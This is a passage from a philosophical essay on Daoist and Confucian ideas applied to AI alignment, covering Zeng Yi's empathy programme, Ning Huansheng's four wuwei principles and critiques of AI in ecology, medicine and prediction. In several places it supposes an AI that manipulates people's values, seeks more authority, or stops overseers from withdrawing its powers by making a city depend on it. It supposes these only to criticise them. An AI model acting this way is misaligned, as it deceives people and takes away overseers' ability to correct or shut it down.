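Zeng and colleagues recognize part of the danger. They point out that an AI with a strong theory of mind could use it to deceive and manipulate people, and that language models can already induce false beliefs in others. This is one reason they want to combine empathy with outside control.

Even sincere empathy can go wrong when the two parties are very different. Zeng and colleagues want a machine to understand others through its own experience and to treat them as it would like them to treat it. Shu and Hu followed this rule when they killed Hundun by giving him the seven openings they had themselves. Most of what is good for a machine may be useless or harmful to people, and vice versa. The paper's partial answer is that humans must set priorities and red lines from outside, because a machine's own standard of justice often fails to match what people want in a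 moral dilemma. These limits help only while the machine still accepts them.

Zeng and colleagues therefore insist on starting early, while people can still control AI, and compare this to teaching a child. An AI that learns empathy while it is weak should remember its own experience and keep caring about weaker beings as it grows stronger. But children mostly grow up about as capable as their parents, and they inherit much the same feelings. A system that could redesign itself might not keep what it learned early on, and Zeng and colleagues do not explain what would prevent this.

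This part of the programme comes closest to *ziran*, because Zeng and colleagues want good behaviour to arise "spontaneously" rather than from a list of dos and don'ts. The *Laozi* also prefers what people do of themselves to what a ruler commands. However, the engineers decide in advance what the machine should do spontaneously, and they keep compulsory limits in case it does something else. This is closer to raising a child well than to leaving the ten thousand things alone, though they have good safety reasons for it.

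### Values that humans and AI shape together

In the last stage, humans and superintelligence would design the values of their society together. Zeng and colleagues see no logical reason why a superintelligence should or would keep to conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Humans would have to change their own values too. The 2023 rules are a first draft that later generations of humans and machines should revise.

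Zeng and colleagues admit that there is "no guarantee" of harmony. Failure on either side ruins the whole project. They claim only that if humans and superintelligence agree on shared values, superintelligence would have "good reasons" to live in harmony with people.

That is true but not very informative, since two parties who already share the values of a symbiotic society have solved most of the problem. The difficult question is why a much stronger party would negotiate. The paper relies on the empathy that engineers gave the superintelligence earlier, so the final stage cannot make up for a failure of intrinsic alignment.

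Joint design could also go badly without open conflict. After ten years of talking with a superintelligence, most people might agree with it about how to use the Earth's resources. They may have learned from a wiser partner, or the superintelligence may have manipulated them. Human and machine values would have moved closer together either way, so Zeng and colleagues need a way to tell the two cases apart without relying on the superintelligence to judge.

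They also want the superintelligence to remain "fundamentally human-centric" while it helps move society beyond human-centred values. Perhaps they mean it should protect people without ranking them above everything else. If so, that protection is one of the few things that should not be open to revision, and the plan would be safer if it made that clear.

### Whether AI will treat people as people treat nature

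Zeng's most distinctive claim links humanity's fate to how people treat other species. In 2023 Zeng, Lu and Sun wrote that if humans cannot live in harmony with existing life, new and more intelligent life is less likely to live in harmony with humans. Two years later Zeng and colleagues made a much stronger claim, that the data people provide, how humanity coexists with nature, and how people interact with AI will "fundamentally determine" how superintelligence perceives and treats humanity.

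In a November 2025 lecture at Peking University's Yenching Academy, Zeng told students that when he asked a generative AI model about ants, it usually described how people can use them, such as in medicine, jam or animal feed. He thought this reflected a human habit of dividing the world into users and things to use. A super AI might see humans much as humans see ants, he said, so people who worry about what it might do to them should ask whether they have ever thought of protecting ants.

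This is a good moral challenge, but as a forecast it needs a mechanism. One possibility is that AI learns attitudes from human writing, and the answers about ants suggest that it does to some extent. But what an AI says about ants does not show how it would act towards people. If that is how AI forms its attitudes, developers might achieve more by changing the training data than humanity could by changing how it treats animals. Human writing also contains plenty of arguments against cruelty, which a model could learn from.

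Alternatively, a superintelligence might judge humans by their own conduct and conclude that they had no right to complain. It would then be acting on some principle of fairness or retribution, and somebody would have to explain where it got that principle. An indifferent superintelligence would not care how people had treated ants, and a truly compassionate one would protect people even if they had behaved badly. Good behaviour towards nature therefore matters mainly if a superintelligence imitates people or holds them to account.

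Zeng and colleagues' emphasis on humanity's record with weaker species is also in tension with their hope that superintelligence will learn morality from humans while "consciously discarding human biases and selfishness". If it can do that, it can discard the human habit of exploiting those species, and the record matters much less than they claim. If it cannot, people should worry about everything else it might copy from them, including how they treat one another.

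The claim resembles Dong Zhongshu's version of the unity of heaven and humanity, with superintelligence replacing heaven as the superior power that responds to human conduct. Zeng does not mention Dong, and citing him would only partly help Zeng's case, since Dong could assume that heaven was just, which cannot be assumed of superintelligence.

### Partner or tool

Zeng's more recent statements are less hopeful about superintelligence. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he says people hope it will be "superaltruistic" but asks what happens if it is "super-malevolent". He still wants AI to develop its own moral intuition and empathy, but he would rather slow down and make it safe than risk something irreversible.

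He was blunter in July 2026. *Zeng Yi: The Risk of AI Replacing Humans and Causing Human Extinction Has Always Existed* (Guancha, 2026), a Chinese news report from the World Peace Forum in Beijing, quotes him as saying that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI. He called for effective control over all AI systems and said that AI should be a tool to assist human decisions, never to replace them. He also said that nobody will ever be able to build a mathematically safe AI.

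The distinction between lifeless machine intelligence and living superintelligence may reconcile the idea of AI as a tool under human control with the idea of AI as a living partner with rights. On this reading, people should control the AI they have now and prepare to share a society with what may come later. But somebody would then have to decide when control should give way to partnership. If no AI can ever be proven safe, people would have to decide without being sure, and they might not be able to reverse the decision.

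By November 2026 Zeng sounded more optimistic, at least about AI that people can already test. He told Guangming Net, a Chinese news site, that research had shown a model can be highly safe without any real loss in its ability to solve problems. He said that one can have both the fish and the bear's paw, meaning safety and development, as a joke on a well-known passage in the Confucian *Mencius* where one has to choose between the two foods. He also proposed that governments help companies find hidden dangers as a public service, and that countries warn one another about serious incidents.

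None of these statements draws on Daoism or the unity of heaven and humanity, and Zeng's programme needs neither. Even without Wang Yangming's four sentences, Churchland's account of mammals would still support the case for empathy. Wang and Ma's *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* also argues for a harmonious society of humans and AI, using evolution and game theory.

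A defender of the tradition could answer, like Yu Ying-shih, that a text can express the unity of heaven and humanity without naming it. Zeng's concern for other species may well owe something to that doctrine, but this is hard to test, and Liu Xiaogan's objection to Yu applies here too. It would be unfair to accuse Zeng of borrowing the doctrine loosely when his argument does not rely on it. The charge is fairer for the true person, because Zeng takes the name from the *Zhuangzi* but leaves out the indifference to life and death that makes the figure a worrying model for a superintelligence.

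## Ning Huansheng: non-coercive action as rules for digital systems

Ning Huansheng, a computer scientist at the University of Science and Technology Beijing, relies on Daoism much more openly than Yi Zeng does. In *Dao and Nature from a Cybernetic Perspective*, Ning, Zhou and Wang (2025) try to turn *wuwei* into rules that engineers and regulators can follow. They think complete non-action no longer works, because technologies like AI could get out of control if left alone.

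Most of their examples are smart cities, power grids and algorithms that make decisions about people. They list artificial general intelligence among their scenarios but say very little about it.

### Four spaces and a Dao with thresholds

In his founding article, *Cyberism* (2025), Ning holds that for about seven million years people lived in physical space, social space and the space of thought, and that computers then added cyberspace. He matches each of the older spaces with a tradition: Confucianism for relations between people, Buddhism for people's relation to their own minds, and Daoism for their relation to nature. He calls the doctrine still missing for cyberspace "Cyberism".

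Daoism does not fit this scheme very well. Much of the advice in the *Laozi* is for rulers, which would put the book in social space, and assigning it to nature encourages readers to confuse *ziran* with the natural world. The 2025 paper on Dao is less strict and applies the *Laozi* to all four spaces.

Ning and his co-authors call the spaces "coupled" because a change in one spreads to the others. Their favourite example is the digital twin, a virtual model that sensors keep matched to a real thing such as a city. Planners use the model to see what is happening in the city, but they also rebuild streets to suit its predictions, so the city may lose whatever the model leaves out. Ning and colleagues add that no model is ever complete, because nobody can put Dao fully into words.

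They define Dao as natural law that contains critical thresholds and guides systems as they develop on their own. A lake, for example, can absorb nutrients up to a certain point, after which its clear water suddenly turns murky. Following Dao means finding such points and not forcing a system past them.

This gives more guidance than a law of physics, which nobody can disobey. An engineer who knows the threshold can predict when the system will change, but needs other grounds for deciding whether it should, such as a preference for clear water. Sometimes people want to cross a threshold, as when a vaccination campaign reaches enough of the population to stop an epidemic.

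The rest of the theory comes from cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in 1948 as the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is negative feedback. A thermostat, for example, compares the measured temperature with a target and turns on the heating or cooling to reduce the difference. Ning and his co-authors see the same mechanism in the *Laozi*'s line that reversal is the movement of Dao.

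However, someone has to choose the thermostat's target. A police state that detects and suppresses dissent also runs on negative feedback and may be very stable, but it is coercive. In a later paper, *Confucianism-Buddhism-Taoism-Cyber*, Ning, Wang and Ding (2026) concede that cybernetics is interventionist and differs significantly from *wuwei*.

### The four principles

The 2025 paper replaces non-action with "limited intervention", which means acting as little as possible and watching how the system responds before doing more. It pairs this with "reversibility auditing", in which people record every intervention and keep the ability to undo it. A stock exchange does something like this when it suspends trading during a crash and reopens once the market calms down.

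Ning and colleagues then set out four principles. (The first also appears in English as "compliance".)

| Principle | Old saying behind it | What a designer or regulator should do | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | When the ruler does nothing, the people transform themselves | Find a system's limits in advance and work within them | A city clears space for floodwater instead of building higher dams |
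| Limitation | Stop before the vessel is full | Keep spare capacity, and don't push one measure to its maximum | Traffic signals keep some spare green time in case of accidents |
| Self-reflection | Reversal is the movement of Dao | Log decisions, explain them, and correct the model when its predictions fail | A lender's model gives the main reasons for refusing a loan |
| Co-governance | Under the best ruler, people say they did it themselves | Share decisions and make clear who is responsible | Companies, officials, technical experts and users write internet rules together |

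Limitation and self-reflection are also based on Confucian sayings, one about going too far and one about examining oneself three times a day. The flood scenario is the most Daoist of the four, because the engineers help the water flow where it would go anyway, much as the sage of chapter 64 assists things without forcing them.

### A traffic agent that asks for more power

A made-up case shows how much the principles can decide. Suppose an AI agent runs a city's traffic lights and has made journeys much faster. It now asks for the power to close roads, set tolls and reroute buses without human approval. This is not far from what Ning's group has in mind. *Research on National Sovereignty and Social Governance Based on Cyber-Physical-Social-Thinking Space* uses Hangzhou's "City Brain" as its example of government becoming more precise and proactive. ("Proactive" is an odd ambition for admirers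 of a ruler whose people barely know he exists.)

Under accommodation, the city would first work out how much traffic each junction and side street can take, and the agent would have to stay below that. This would stop it from sending the evening rush down a narrow street because the route is quick. It is harder to apply accommodation to tolls. Drivers produce congestion of themselves when nobody interferes, so accommodation seems to imply leaving them alone until the network is close to jamming. But a city that wants less driving altogether has a good reason to charge for it every day, and the principle gives no way to decide whether that aim is acceptable.

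The principle of limitation covers almost exactly this kind of system. If the agent gained its speed by using up all the spare green time, a small accident could paralyse the whole network, so the city should refuse to let it go further. But the principle limits how hard the agent pushes the traffic, not how much authority it has. An agent could control every road and still comply by leaving generous margins on all of them.

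Self-reflection gives the city more guidance. The city could let the agent close roads in one district for three months, provided it records every closure and gives reasons people can follow. Officials would compare the agent's predictions with the results and withdraw the power if it did badly. They could not reverse all the harm, since reopening a road doesn't help a patient whose ambulance arrived late. The city might also keep the formal right to withdraw the power but be unable to use it in practice, because it had dismissed everyone who knew how to run the traffic lights.

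Co-governance means that the agent cannot approve its own request. Hospitals, bus companies and residents would all have a say, and some person or office would be accountable for mistakes. The principle doesn't explain how to resolve disagreements between them, for example when faster commutes mean more noise outside someone's bedroom. Ning and his co-authors speak of a "human-machine community", but they want humans to supervise the AI and set its value boundaries, so presumably the agent would advise but not vote.

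Applied together, the principles lead to a small trial that the city records and can call off. This is a good answer, and a transport department unfamiliar with Laozi would probably give the same one.

### If the agent is more than a tool

The traffic case assumes that the agent is a piece of equipment. Ning and colleagues are less sure of this in the 2026 paper, where they describe drone swarms and robots in ecosystems as "cyber-physical beings" and ask whether the concept of nature should expand to include technology. They also discuss silicon-based life. If life depends on what a thing does and not on what it is made of, a machine that organises itself and adapts to its surroundings might qualify. They ask whether people would have any reason to deny recognition to an AI that simulated or surpassed human rationality and moral agency. They leave most of these questions open. Ning, Wang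 and Ding (2025) take up related questions about human-like machines and virtual humans in *Forms and Philosophical Problems of Natural Persons, Digital Humans, and Robots*.

The answers would change what the four principles require. Accommodation requires engineers to respect systems that organise themselves. If the traffic agent is such a system, with a naturalness of its own, then switching it off or restoring last month's version looks like the forcing that accommodation forbids. If it is only an artefact, rolling it back harms nobody. Nobody can apply the principles without first deciding what AI is, and neither paper settles that question.

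In the 2026 paper, Ning and his co-authors also raise a useful doubt about the unity of heaven and humanity. They ask whether the ecosystem or the algorithms and engineers give nature its "voice" when sensors feed the state of a river or a power grid into public decisions. Such a system may look like a new form of that unity, with nature steering society. The same doubt applies to the traffic agent, because it acts on whatever its designers chose to measure.

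### Daoist design for apps and classrooms

Other researchers have drawn quite different design rules from the same books. Zhu and colleagues wanted to know how Daoists reflect on their lives, because most self-reflection technology shows people data about themselves with the aim of getting them to improve. Between March and July 2025, they interviewed eleven priests, four scholars, two practitioners and one person who was both a scholar and a practitioner, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Twelve of the eighteen lived in Singapore, and none lived in mainland China. The researchers then coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

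They found three kinds of reflection. In *stillness*, people quiet the mind and let go of their social roles. In *resonance*, they listen to their breath and body and observe their surroundings without rushing to judge. In *emergence*, they adjust to the rhythms of their body, situation and surroundings, and come to see themselves as part of something larger. Several participants were wary of devices. A priest called the phone a distraction, and another participant worried that screen-time figures make people fixate on the number instead of their situation.

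From this, Zhu and colleagues propose tracking tools that automatically erase their data at regular intervals, and devices that stay in the background. They did not build or test either. The interviews are decent evidence of how some committed Daoists think, but they do not show that erasing the data would help anyone else.

Ning's self-reflection principle calls for complete records, preferably on a blockchain so that nobody can alter them, while Zhu and colleagues want technology to practise "the art of forgetting". Both can be right, since a person may be happier without last year's step counts and a city still needs to know why its agent closed a bridge. Daoist texts can be quoted in support of either, but the choice between keeping and deleting records depends on what they are for.

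Xie (2026), in *Alternative AI Philosophy*, applies Daoism to education through readings of the classics and modern scholarship, with no participants or experiments. Xie's model for the learner is the true person (*zhenren*), who must do the work of self-cultivation personally. AI may help as a furnace helps an alchemist, but students who let it think for them miss the point of learning.

Xie treats this handing over of thought as forced action, the opposite of *wuwei*. That seems doubtful, because students hand their essays to a chatbot spontaneously, and teachers have to force them to stop. The argument about self-cultivation, which takes years of effort, is better. It also fills a gap in the traffic case, because if the city's engineers keep running some of the lights themselves, they will still know how to do it when they need to take the agent's powers away.

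Xie and Ning both start from the idea that Dao is beyond full understanding, but they disagree about opacity. Ning and his co-authors conclude that people must admit what they don't know, demand explanations for what algorithms do, and never use a black box as an excuse. Xie concludes that people should accept the limits of understanding and not force everything to be transparent. Xie's position makes much more sense for the source of all things than for a company's product. A student who gets an unfair grade from an algorithm needs a reason and a way to appeal.

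### How much comes from non-coercive action

Most of the advice in the 2025 paper does not depend on its quotations from the *Laozi*. Engineers already use negative feedback, backup lines, pilot schemes and audit logs. Ning and colleagues even support their new version of non-action with an OECD report on regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new products under supervision. They support small-scale trials with a 1996 article in which the ecologists C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe criticised "command and control" in managing natural resources.

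The paper concludes that many real cases show the value of its principles. But power grids had spare lines long before anyone described the practice as Daoist. The case closest to *wuwei* is the manufacturer Kutesmart, whose managers stopped directing production in detail and let front-line teams adjust it using live data. The paper reports great gains in efficiency but gives no figures or comparison with other factories, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from managers holding back and how much from better data.

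*Wuwei* still adds to the rules a presumption in favour of what people and things do by themselves, so whoever wants to interfere has to justify it. Negative feedback alone gives an engineer no reason to intervene rarely, since a controller can correct a system a thousand times a second. An engineer could also adopt this presumption for other reasons.

The rules leave out the suspicion of the ruler's own desires that is also part of *wuwei* in the *Laozi*. A traffic system could satisfy all four principles and still exist mainly to make the mayor famous. The principles govern how people pursue a goal but offer little guidance on which goals to give up. They would not have answered the objection of the gardener who refused the well-sweep, because an audit log would not have changed his mind about using it.

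### An agent its overseers cannot match

The four principles work best when people understand the system at least roughly and can stop it. With a superintelligence, they might be able to do neither. People who don't understand a system can't judge its explanations, which is the same problem Zeng sees in human feedback, and a false explanation could be more convincing than the true one. Ning and colleagues respond to the opacity of models by keeping a human responsible, such as a doctor who answers for an AI's diagnosis. This gives patients someone to blame but doesn't help the doctor tell whether the diagnosis is right.

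Reversibility has the same weakness. An exchange can suspend trading because the market can't prevent it, but a very capable agent might work out that people were about to withdraw its powers and stop them, perhaps by making the city too dependent on it to function without it. Thresholds are also hard to identify. Ecologists can learn at what point lakes turn murky by observing them, but people may get only one chance to learn at what point they lose control of an AI.

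The saying behind co-governance is alarming when applied to a superintelligence, because people would also say that they did everything themselves if it manipulated them without their noticing. Ning's self-reflection principle improves on the *Laozi* by making decisions public to guard against this, but the public would still have to understand those decisions.

Ning and his co-authors say that algorithms lack human emotions and conscience and "cannot overstep their role". This is a sensible demand to make of today's systems, but stating it does not provide a way to enforce it on stronger ones.

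The principles look more promising as instructions to the AI itself. A superintelligence that followed them would act in small steps, leave room for its own mistakes, let people undo its actions, and not decide for them. Some AI safety researchers already try to train agents to avoid large or irreversible side effects, without drawing on Daoism. But Ning and his co-authors address their rules to designers and regulators, and do not explain how to build an agent that would follow the rules even when nobody could force it to. The sage in chapter 64 holds back because of his character, and engineers do not yet know how to build an AI with that character.

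## Unity and following nature as limits on AI

Ning's rules are for people who already have an AI system and want to run it well. Other authors in Chinese journals use the unity of heaven and humanity, naturalness and non-coercive action to argue that people should sometimes use less AI, or do without it. They worry about pollution, lost skills and patients who get too much treatment, and say very little about living with superintelligence.

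### AI's environmental cost

Hu (2026), in *The Harmony between "Unity of Heaven and Man" and "Instrumental Rationality"*, starts from the growing environmental risks of generative AI. Some developers have responded with "green AI", and governments have written green aims into their policies. Hu thinks this is not enough while instrumental rationality still dominates how the world develops and governs AI. Instrumental rationality means looking for efficient means to an end without asking whether the end is worth pursuing. Hu sees its limits in the difficulties regulators face when they step in only after harm has happened.

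This argument has some merit, because better engineering cannot settle how much AI is enough. If engineers halve the electricity a model needs for each answer, and people then ask for three times as many answers because they are cheaper, total consumption rises by half.

Hu looks for guidance in the unity of heaven and humanity, finding in it a view of the world as an organic whole, a dialectical way of thinking and an ecological ethic. Hu wants to reconcile instrumental reason with this older outlook, not abolish it, and calls the result "ecological rationality". Hu wants it to shape thought, institutions and conduct. In practice, this might mean that engineers care about the river that cools their data centre, that the law requires the company to account for the water before building, and that users don't generate fifty images when they need one.

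Institutions would probably have to impose most of these limits. As Fan He points out, people in northern China admired harmony with nature but still cut down the region's forests. Other scholars reach similar conclusions. Zhu Yue's *A Legal-Technical Governance Approach for Artificial Intelligence to Implement Green Principle* (2026) also starts from AI's energy use, but turns to law and engineering. Li Juan's *The Integral Reconstruction of Ecological Civilization in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also wants people to become more ecologically rational, but argues from a theory of ecological civilisation. The old doctrine may still give people a motive to obey green rules when nobody is checking.

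Ecological rationality is an incomplete limit on superintelligence because it restricts what a system consumes but not what it can do. A dangerous AI that ran on solar power would satisfy it.

### Cook Ding and the smart knife

Wang Qian and Zhang Wei (2026), philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, argue more broadly in *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development* that engineers should not build everything they can. They combine Norbert Wiener's phrase "the human use of human beings" with Marx's view that labour makes people human. In their view, machines should spare people harmful drudgery, but not all work, even if society could keep everyone in comfort. Part of the reason is that people who no longer do anything may lose the abilities they need to run a society. If an automated world then began to damage justice or the environment, they might be unable to correct it.

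Wang and Zhang develop this through the story of Cook Ding. Suppose someone invents a "smart knife" that sees through the whole ox, finds the tiniest gaps between the joints and cuts by itself, faster and more cleanly than Ding. If only the carved ox matters, nobody needs Ding any more. But the knife is expensive, uses energy and needs people to repair it. To keep it busy, farmers would have to send their cattle to a central slaughterhouse, which would then send the meat back out. Ding would also lose work that he enjoys and that keeps him healthy.

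In the story, Ding says he loves Dao, which goes beyond skill. Wang and Zhang distinguish a small Dao, which concerns only the cook, the knife and the ox, from a great Dao, which also concerns society, the environment, morality and health. The smart knife is good by the standards of the small Dao but bad by those of the great one. "Governing technique by the Way" (*yi dao yu shu*) means that people choose which techniques to use according to the great Dao.

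However, much of the case against the knife is about cost, and costs tend to fall. If a cheap, portable version used very little power, the main remaining objection would be the loss to Ding. That loss is a good reason to let him keep carving, but less clearly a reason for a restaurant not to buy the knife.

Wang and Zhang define the great Dao as the most reasonable and optimised way of coordinating all these concerns. This is very different from the Dao of the *Laozi*, which is the source of all things. It is also an odd standard for restraining machines, which are often very good at optimising. A superintelligence might find the best balance more reliably than any group of people.

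Wang and Zhang would deny this, because they think AI imitates only some functions of the left half of the brain, and only the slow, deliberate thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2. Intuition, imagination and inspiration belong to what Chinese tradition calls the heart (*xin*), and they think AI cannot replace these even in principle. They therefore dismiss the fear that AI might one day rule humans, and blame that fear on people "deifying" AI.

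This is the weakest part of the argument. Neural networks learn from huge numbers of examples, which is more like trained intuition than step-by-step logic, or System 2, and critics complained for years that they were bad at the latter. In any case, a machine would not need a heart in this sense to take control away from people.

### Human instincts and when to stop

Wang and Zhang are more convincing about what AI does to its users. They take "following nature" (*shunying ziran*) to mean that technology should fit both natural laws and people's inborn nature. They want to protect abilities such as perceiving, feeling, acting and dealing with others. They say AI usually helps with these, but beyond some point may weaken them irreversibly. They mention children whose eyesight suffers from screens, and doctors who can no longer talk to patients or judge an illness as a whole. A robot that cares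 for old people should not reduce their contact with others or give their children an excuse to stay away. Wang and Zhang would ban any invention that harms people's inborn nature, violates their dignity and damages society and the environment.

This is close to the *Zhuangzi*'s chapter on Bo Le's horses, with people in the horses' place. But it needs some way to tell which abilities people must keep. Writing probably weakened people's memories, yet few would give up writing. Irreversibility is the most useful test, because people who have lost an ability may be unable to change their minds. It is also hard to apply in time, since Wang and Zhang say such losses build up unnoticed and often become obvious only when it is too late to reverse them.

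Some losses affect a whole culture. Wang and Zhang borrow an example from the American philosopher Carl Mitcham, in which a child who practises calligraphy with an ordinary brush seems to be holding an ancestor's hand. With an AI brush that writes beautifully by itself, it is no longer clear whose hand the child is holding.

The proposed safeguards apply both before and during development. Before development, engineers and ethicists would assess each line of work together and decide whether it should continue. Engineers, managers and officials may pay too much attention to the benefits, while humanists and the public worry about morality but may miss the real problem in the technology. Neither side should therefore decide alone. During development, governance would adapt as problems appeared. Ethics reviewers would check risky projects, AI would take over human abilities only gradually, and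 designers would build protection into products, such as a screen that makes young readers take breaks.

People would also review the results at intervals and change course. Wang and Zhang think this requires a "psychological distance" from AI and, where necessary, other ways of living and working that preserve it. This resembles the small state in chapter 80 of the *Laozi*, where people have boats but don't use them.

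The power to stop a line of research before it starts goes further than anything in Ning's four principles. But assessors mostly find the dangers they look for, and a panel that shared Wang and Zhang's view of machine rule would have no reason to check whether a system could escape human control.

### Medicine and the natural course of life

Jiang Li's *The "Shu" and "Dao" of AI in healthcare* (2025) applies the contrast between technique (*shu*) and the Way (*dao*) to hospitals. According to Jiang, hospitals overuse AI when they adopt it without enough evidence, or when it replaces a doctor's judgement or overlooks what is particular about a patient.

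Jiang combines chapter 25 of the *Laozi* with the *Yellow Emperor's Inner Classic*, an ancient medical work that advises people to live in step with yin and yang and the four seasons. Jiang concludes that doctors should respect the body's own processes and not let AI lead them into excessive treatment. Techniques such as gene editing and organ transplantation need careful assessment because they may do irreversible harm. Jiang takes non-coercive action to mean that AI supplies data and suggestions while the doctor decides. Jiang also applies the idea that things pushed to an extreme turn into their opposites. Doctors who use every possible technique to hold off death may leave a patient with a life that few people would want.

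The last point is the article's best use of Daoism. A system that predicts which treatments will prolong life may always suggest another, and *wuwei* gives the doctor a reason to ask whether anyone should act at all.

The natural course of life is a poor guide in most other cases, since an infected appendix also follows its natural course. A kidney transplant is highly unnatural, but people whose kidneys have failed are usually very glad to receive one. To tell good interventions from excessive ones, Jiang needs evidence and the patient's wishes. Jiang's conclusion relies on the usual principles of medical ethics, which already require doctors to respect patients' choices, avoid harm, do good and be fair.

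Jiang interprets the unity of heaven and humanity as care for the whole person, body and mind, in their surroundings. AI could help by collecting physical and psychological data and drawing up personal health plans. This is in tension with Jiang's concern for privacy, because a system that covers more of a person's life has to record more about them.

The same article also uses Daoism to support AI. The *Zhuangzi* praises Laozi for being tolerant towards things, and Jiang infers that doctors should embrace AI and not give it up out of fear. Jiang concedes that "Dao follows naturalness" might count against medical AI in general, but argues for a balanced view by quoting chapter 36 of the *Laozi*, where whoever wants to weaken something must first strengthen it. The line is an odd choice, since it could just as easily serve as a warning about a technology at the height of its success. If Daoism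 can be used to argue both for and against adopting AI, a hospital has to decide on other grounds.

### Artifice outside the unity

In all three articles, AI is a technique for people to govern. Hu treats it as a source of environmental harm, Jiang as the doctor's assistant, and Wang and Zhang as a tool. In these articles, unity or harmony with nature is a relationship between humans and nature. AI can help people maintain that relationship or get in the way of it, but is not a partner in it.

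This suggests an argument against extending the unity to AI, though none of the three sets it out in full. Humans can be one with heaven because their nature comes from heaven. AI gets its form and purposes from people, so it has no place of its own in the unity and matters only through its effects on those who have one.

Lu Jun comes closest to stating the main premise, arguing that AI rests on the regularities of language, mathematics and physics but is not a natural thing, because human purposes shape its design and use. The *Zhuangzi* supports this view by attributing the ox's feet to heaven and the ring in its nose to humans. Song similarly remarks that AI is not a natural development and may need suppressing.

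If the argument works, people can retrain an AI or switch it off without violating any naturalness of its own. But a thing's origin is a doubtful test of its nature. People bred dogs for hunting and guarding, yet dogs have a nature that a good owner respects. An AI that developed aims nobody had given it would also count against the claim that all its purposes come from people.

Calling AI a tool does not ensure that it remains one, either. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment*, count the tool theory among the mistakes that could lead humans to take on AI's values. They describe three stages, in which deception about values leads to a surrender of human sovereignty and then to "reverse colonisation". Their remedy is for people to accept a balance between humans and AI as two subjects. This is risky if one is much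 stronger than the other, but the danger they describe does not depend on whether AI is natural.

### Whether AI becomes part of nature once it exists

An advocate of symbiosis can reply that AI's origin stops mattering once AI exists, because it is then one more thing in the world that people have to live with, as they live with rivers and wolves. How much the advocate concedes by saying this depends on what "part of nature" means.

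Calling AI natural may mean only that it consists of matter and obeys physical laws, as Capra says of the automaton. But then everything that exists is natural, and Hu can no longer object that a data centre disrupts people's unity with nature, because the data centre is as natural as the river it heats. An advocate who includes AI in the unity on these grounds can no longer use the unity to criticise anything. Lu Feng (2026), in *On the Deep Ideological Obstacles to the Construction of Ecological Civilization*, treats physicalism, the view that everything is physical, as an obstacle to ecological thinking, and worries that computer science is spreading a version of it.

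A more plausible meaning is that AI settles in, as dogs did, until people and machines have adapted to each other. But something can become part of nature without being good for the people who live alongside it. Europeans brought rabbits to Australia, where they are now thoroughly part of nature, and farmers still put up fences against them.

O'Neill's distinction between what is natural and what is *ziran* lets us accept that AI is part of nature and still claim the right to restrain it. But advocates of symbiosis then need a further argument for partnership between humans and AI, because being part of nature isn't enough to establish it.

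The advocate could go further and claim that AI acquires a naturalness of its own, which people should assist rather than force. This would make AI something like a partner, but retraining it would start to look like what Bo Le did to the horses, and people would have to give up correcting it while they were still unsure whether it was safe. A company could also create a million new beings with a claim to respect by copying a file.

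The advocate can partly answer this objection by adding that people may restrain any being that endangers others, however natural it is. That seems right, but then how people should treat AI depends mostly on the danger it poses and very little on its place in nature. The reply also cannot justify building superintelligence, since it applies only once superintelligence exists.

### Adding intelligence to the phrase

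Xiang and Shen (2025) make the strongest recent attempt to apply *tian ren he yi* to AI. *Harmony of Nature, Humanity, and Intelligence in the Co-Evolution of Humans and Machines* changes the phrase to *tian ren zhi yi*, meaning that heaven, humanity and intelligence are one.

They sort symbiosis by who benefits: humans alone may gain, machines may gain at human expense, both may gain, or the relationship may do damage as it develops. They describe machines passing from tools to equals, then to superhuman competitors, and finally to alien opponents. Once machines become self-aware, they may make their own benefit their main goal, and humans may go from being their masters to being their servants.

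Xiang and Shen hope that the three-part harmony can prevent this. It would keep humans deeply involved in what AI does, allow innovation while controlling its risks, develop emotional resonance between humans and machines, and use equal rights to guard against technological domination. Humans should always remain the primary party, even if machines become conscious.

The new phrase supports the artifice argument more than it seems to. If AI belonged to heaven as soon as it existed, the old phrase would already cover it without an added word for intelligence. Xiang and Shen also give humans permanent priority, which brings them closer to Wang and Zhang than their talk of oneness suggests. They do not explain why a machine that put its own benefit first would accept second place.

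An advocate of symbiosis might do better not to appeal to nature. Xia Yonghong, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, bases "value symbiosis" on mutual benefit and mutual recognition, which don't require AI to be natural. They do require it to benefit people and recognise their claims, and deciding whether AI belongs to heaven can't establish that it does.

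## Daoist doubts about prediction, control and machine brilliance

Proposals for human–AI symbiosis usually assume that a human or machine can understand a complicated system well enough to steer it. The philosophers Paul D'Ambrosio, Robin Wang and Yuk Hui draw on Daoist texts to ask how far such understanding can go. None of them promises that humans and AI will live well together.

### Patterns, prediction and control

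D'Ambrosio (2025), in *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises*, finds three assumptions behind enthusiasm for AI: the world consists of patterns that people can know, AI can use these patterns to make predictions, and good predictions give people control. He quotes Mark Zuckerberg betting that a fundamental mathematical law underlies human relationships.

D'Ambrosio, an American at East China Normal University in Shanghai, writes that the *Laozi* and the *Zhuangzi* have "absolutely nothing to say about AI", and he uses them only to prompt reflection. This mostly protects him from the charge of loose borrowing, but it also means he can't rely on Laozi's authority to support his arguments.

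D'Ambrosio disputes the idea of knowable patterns by citing chapter 2 of the *Laozi*, where ugliness appears as soon as everyone knows beauty as beauty. He takes this to mean that every category leaves something out and makes people overlook it. The *Zhuangzi* opens with a giant bird and a small one that laughs at it. D'Ambrosio points out that the big bird, whose view readers tend to prefer, sees little except blue sky from such a height. An AI trained on millions of medical records may similarly capture a great deal about patients in general but miss what is unusual about one of them.

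Another problem with prediction is that AI often helps to bring about what it predicts. When Netflix recommends a film, it predicts that people who see the film on their screens will click on it, not that they would have found it anyway. Similarly, when police software sends officers to look for crime in a district, they will probably find some, and their reports then become evidence that the district is dangerous.

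D'Ambrosio compares such models to Confucian ethics. In the *Analects*, Master You predicts that people who respect their parents will rarely cause disorder, so families can produce good subjects by teaching respect. In chapter 18 of the *Laozi*, people start talking about humaneness and duty only after they have abandoned the great Dao. The *Laozi* passage doesn't show that Master You's prediction is false, though it may be a good criticism of moralists. The Netflix example is better evidence against trusting predictions.

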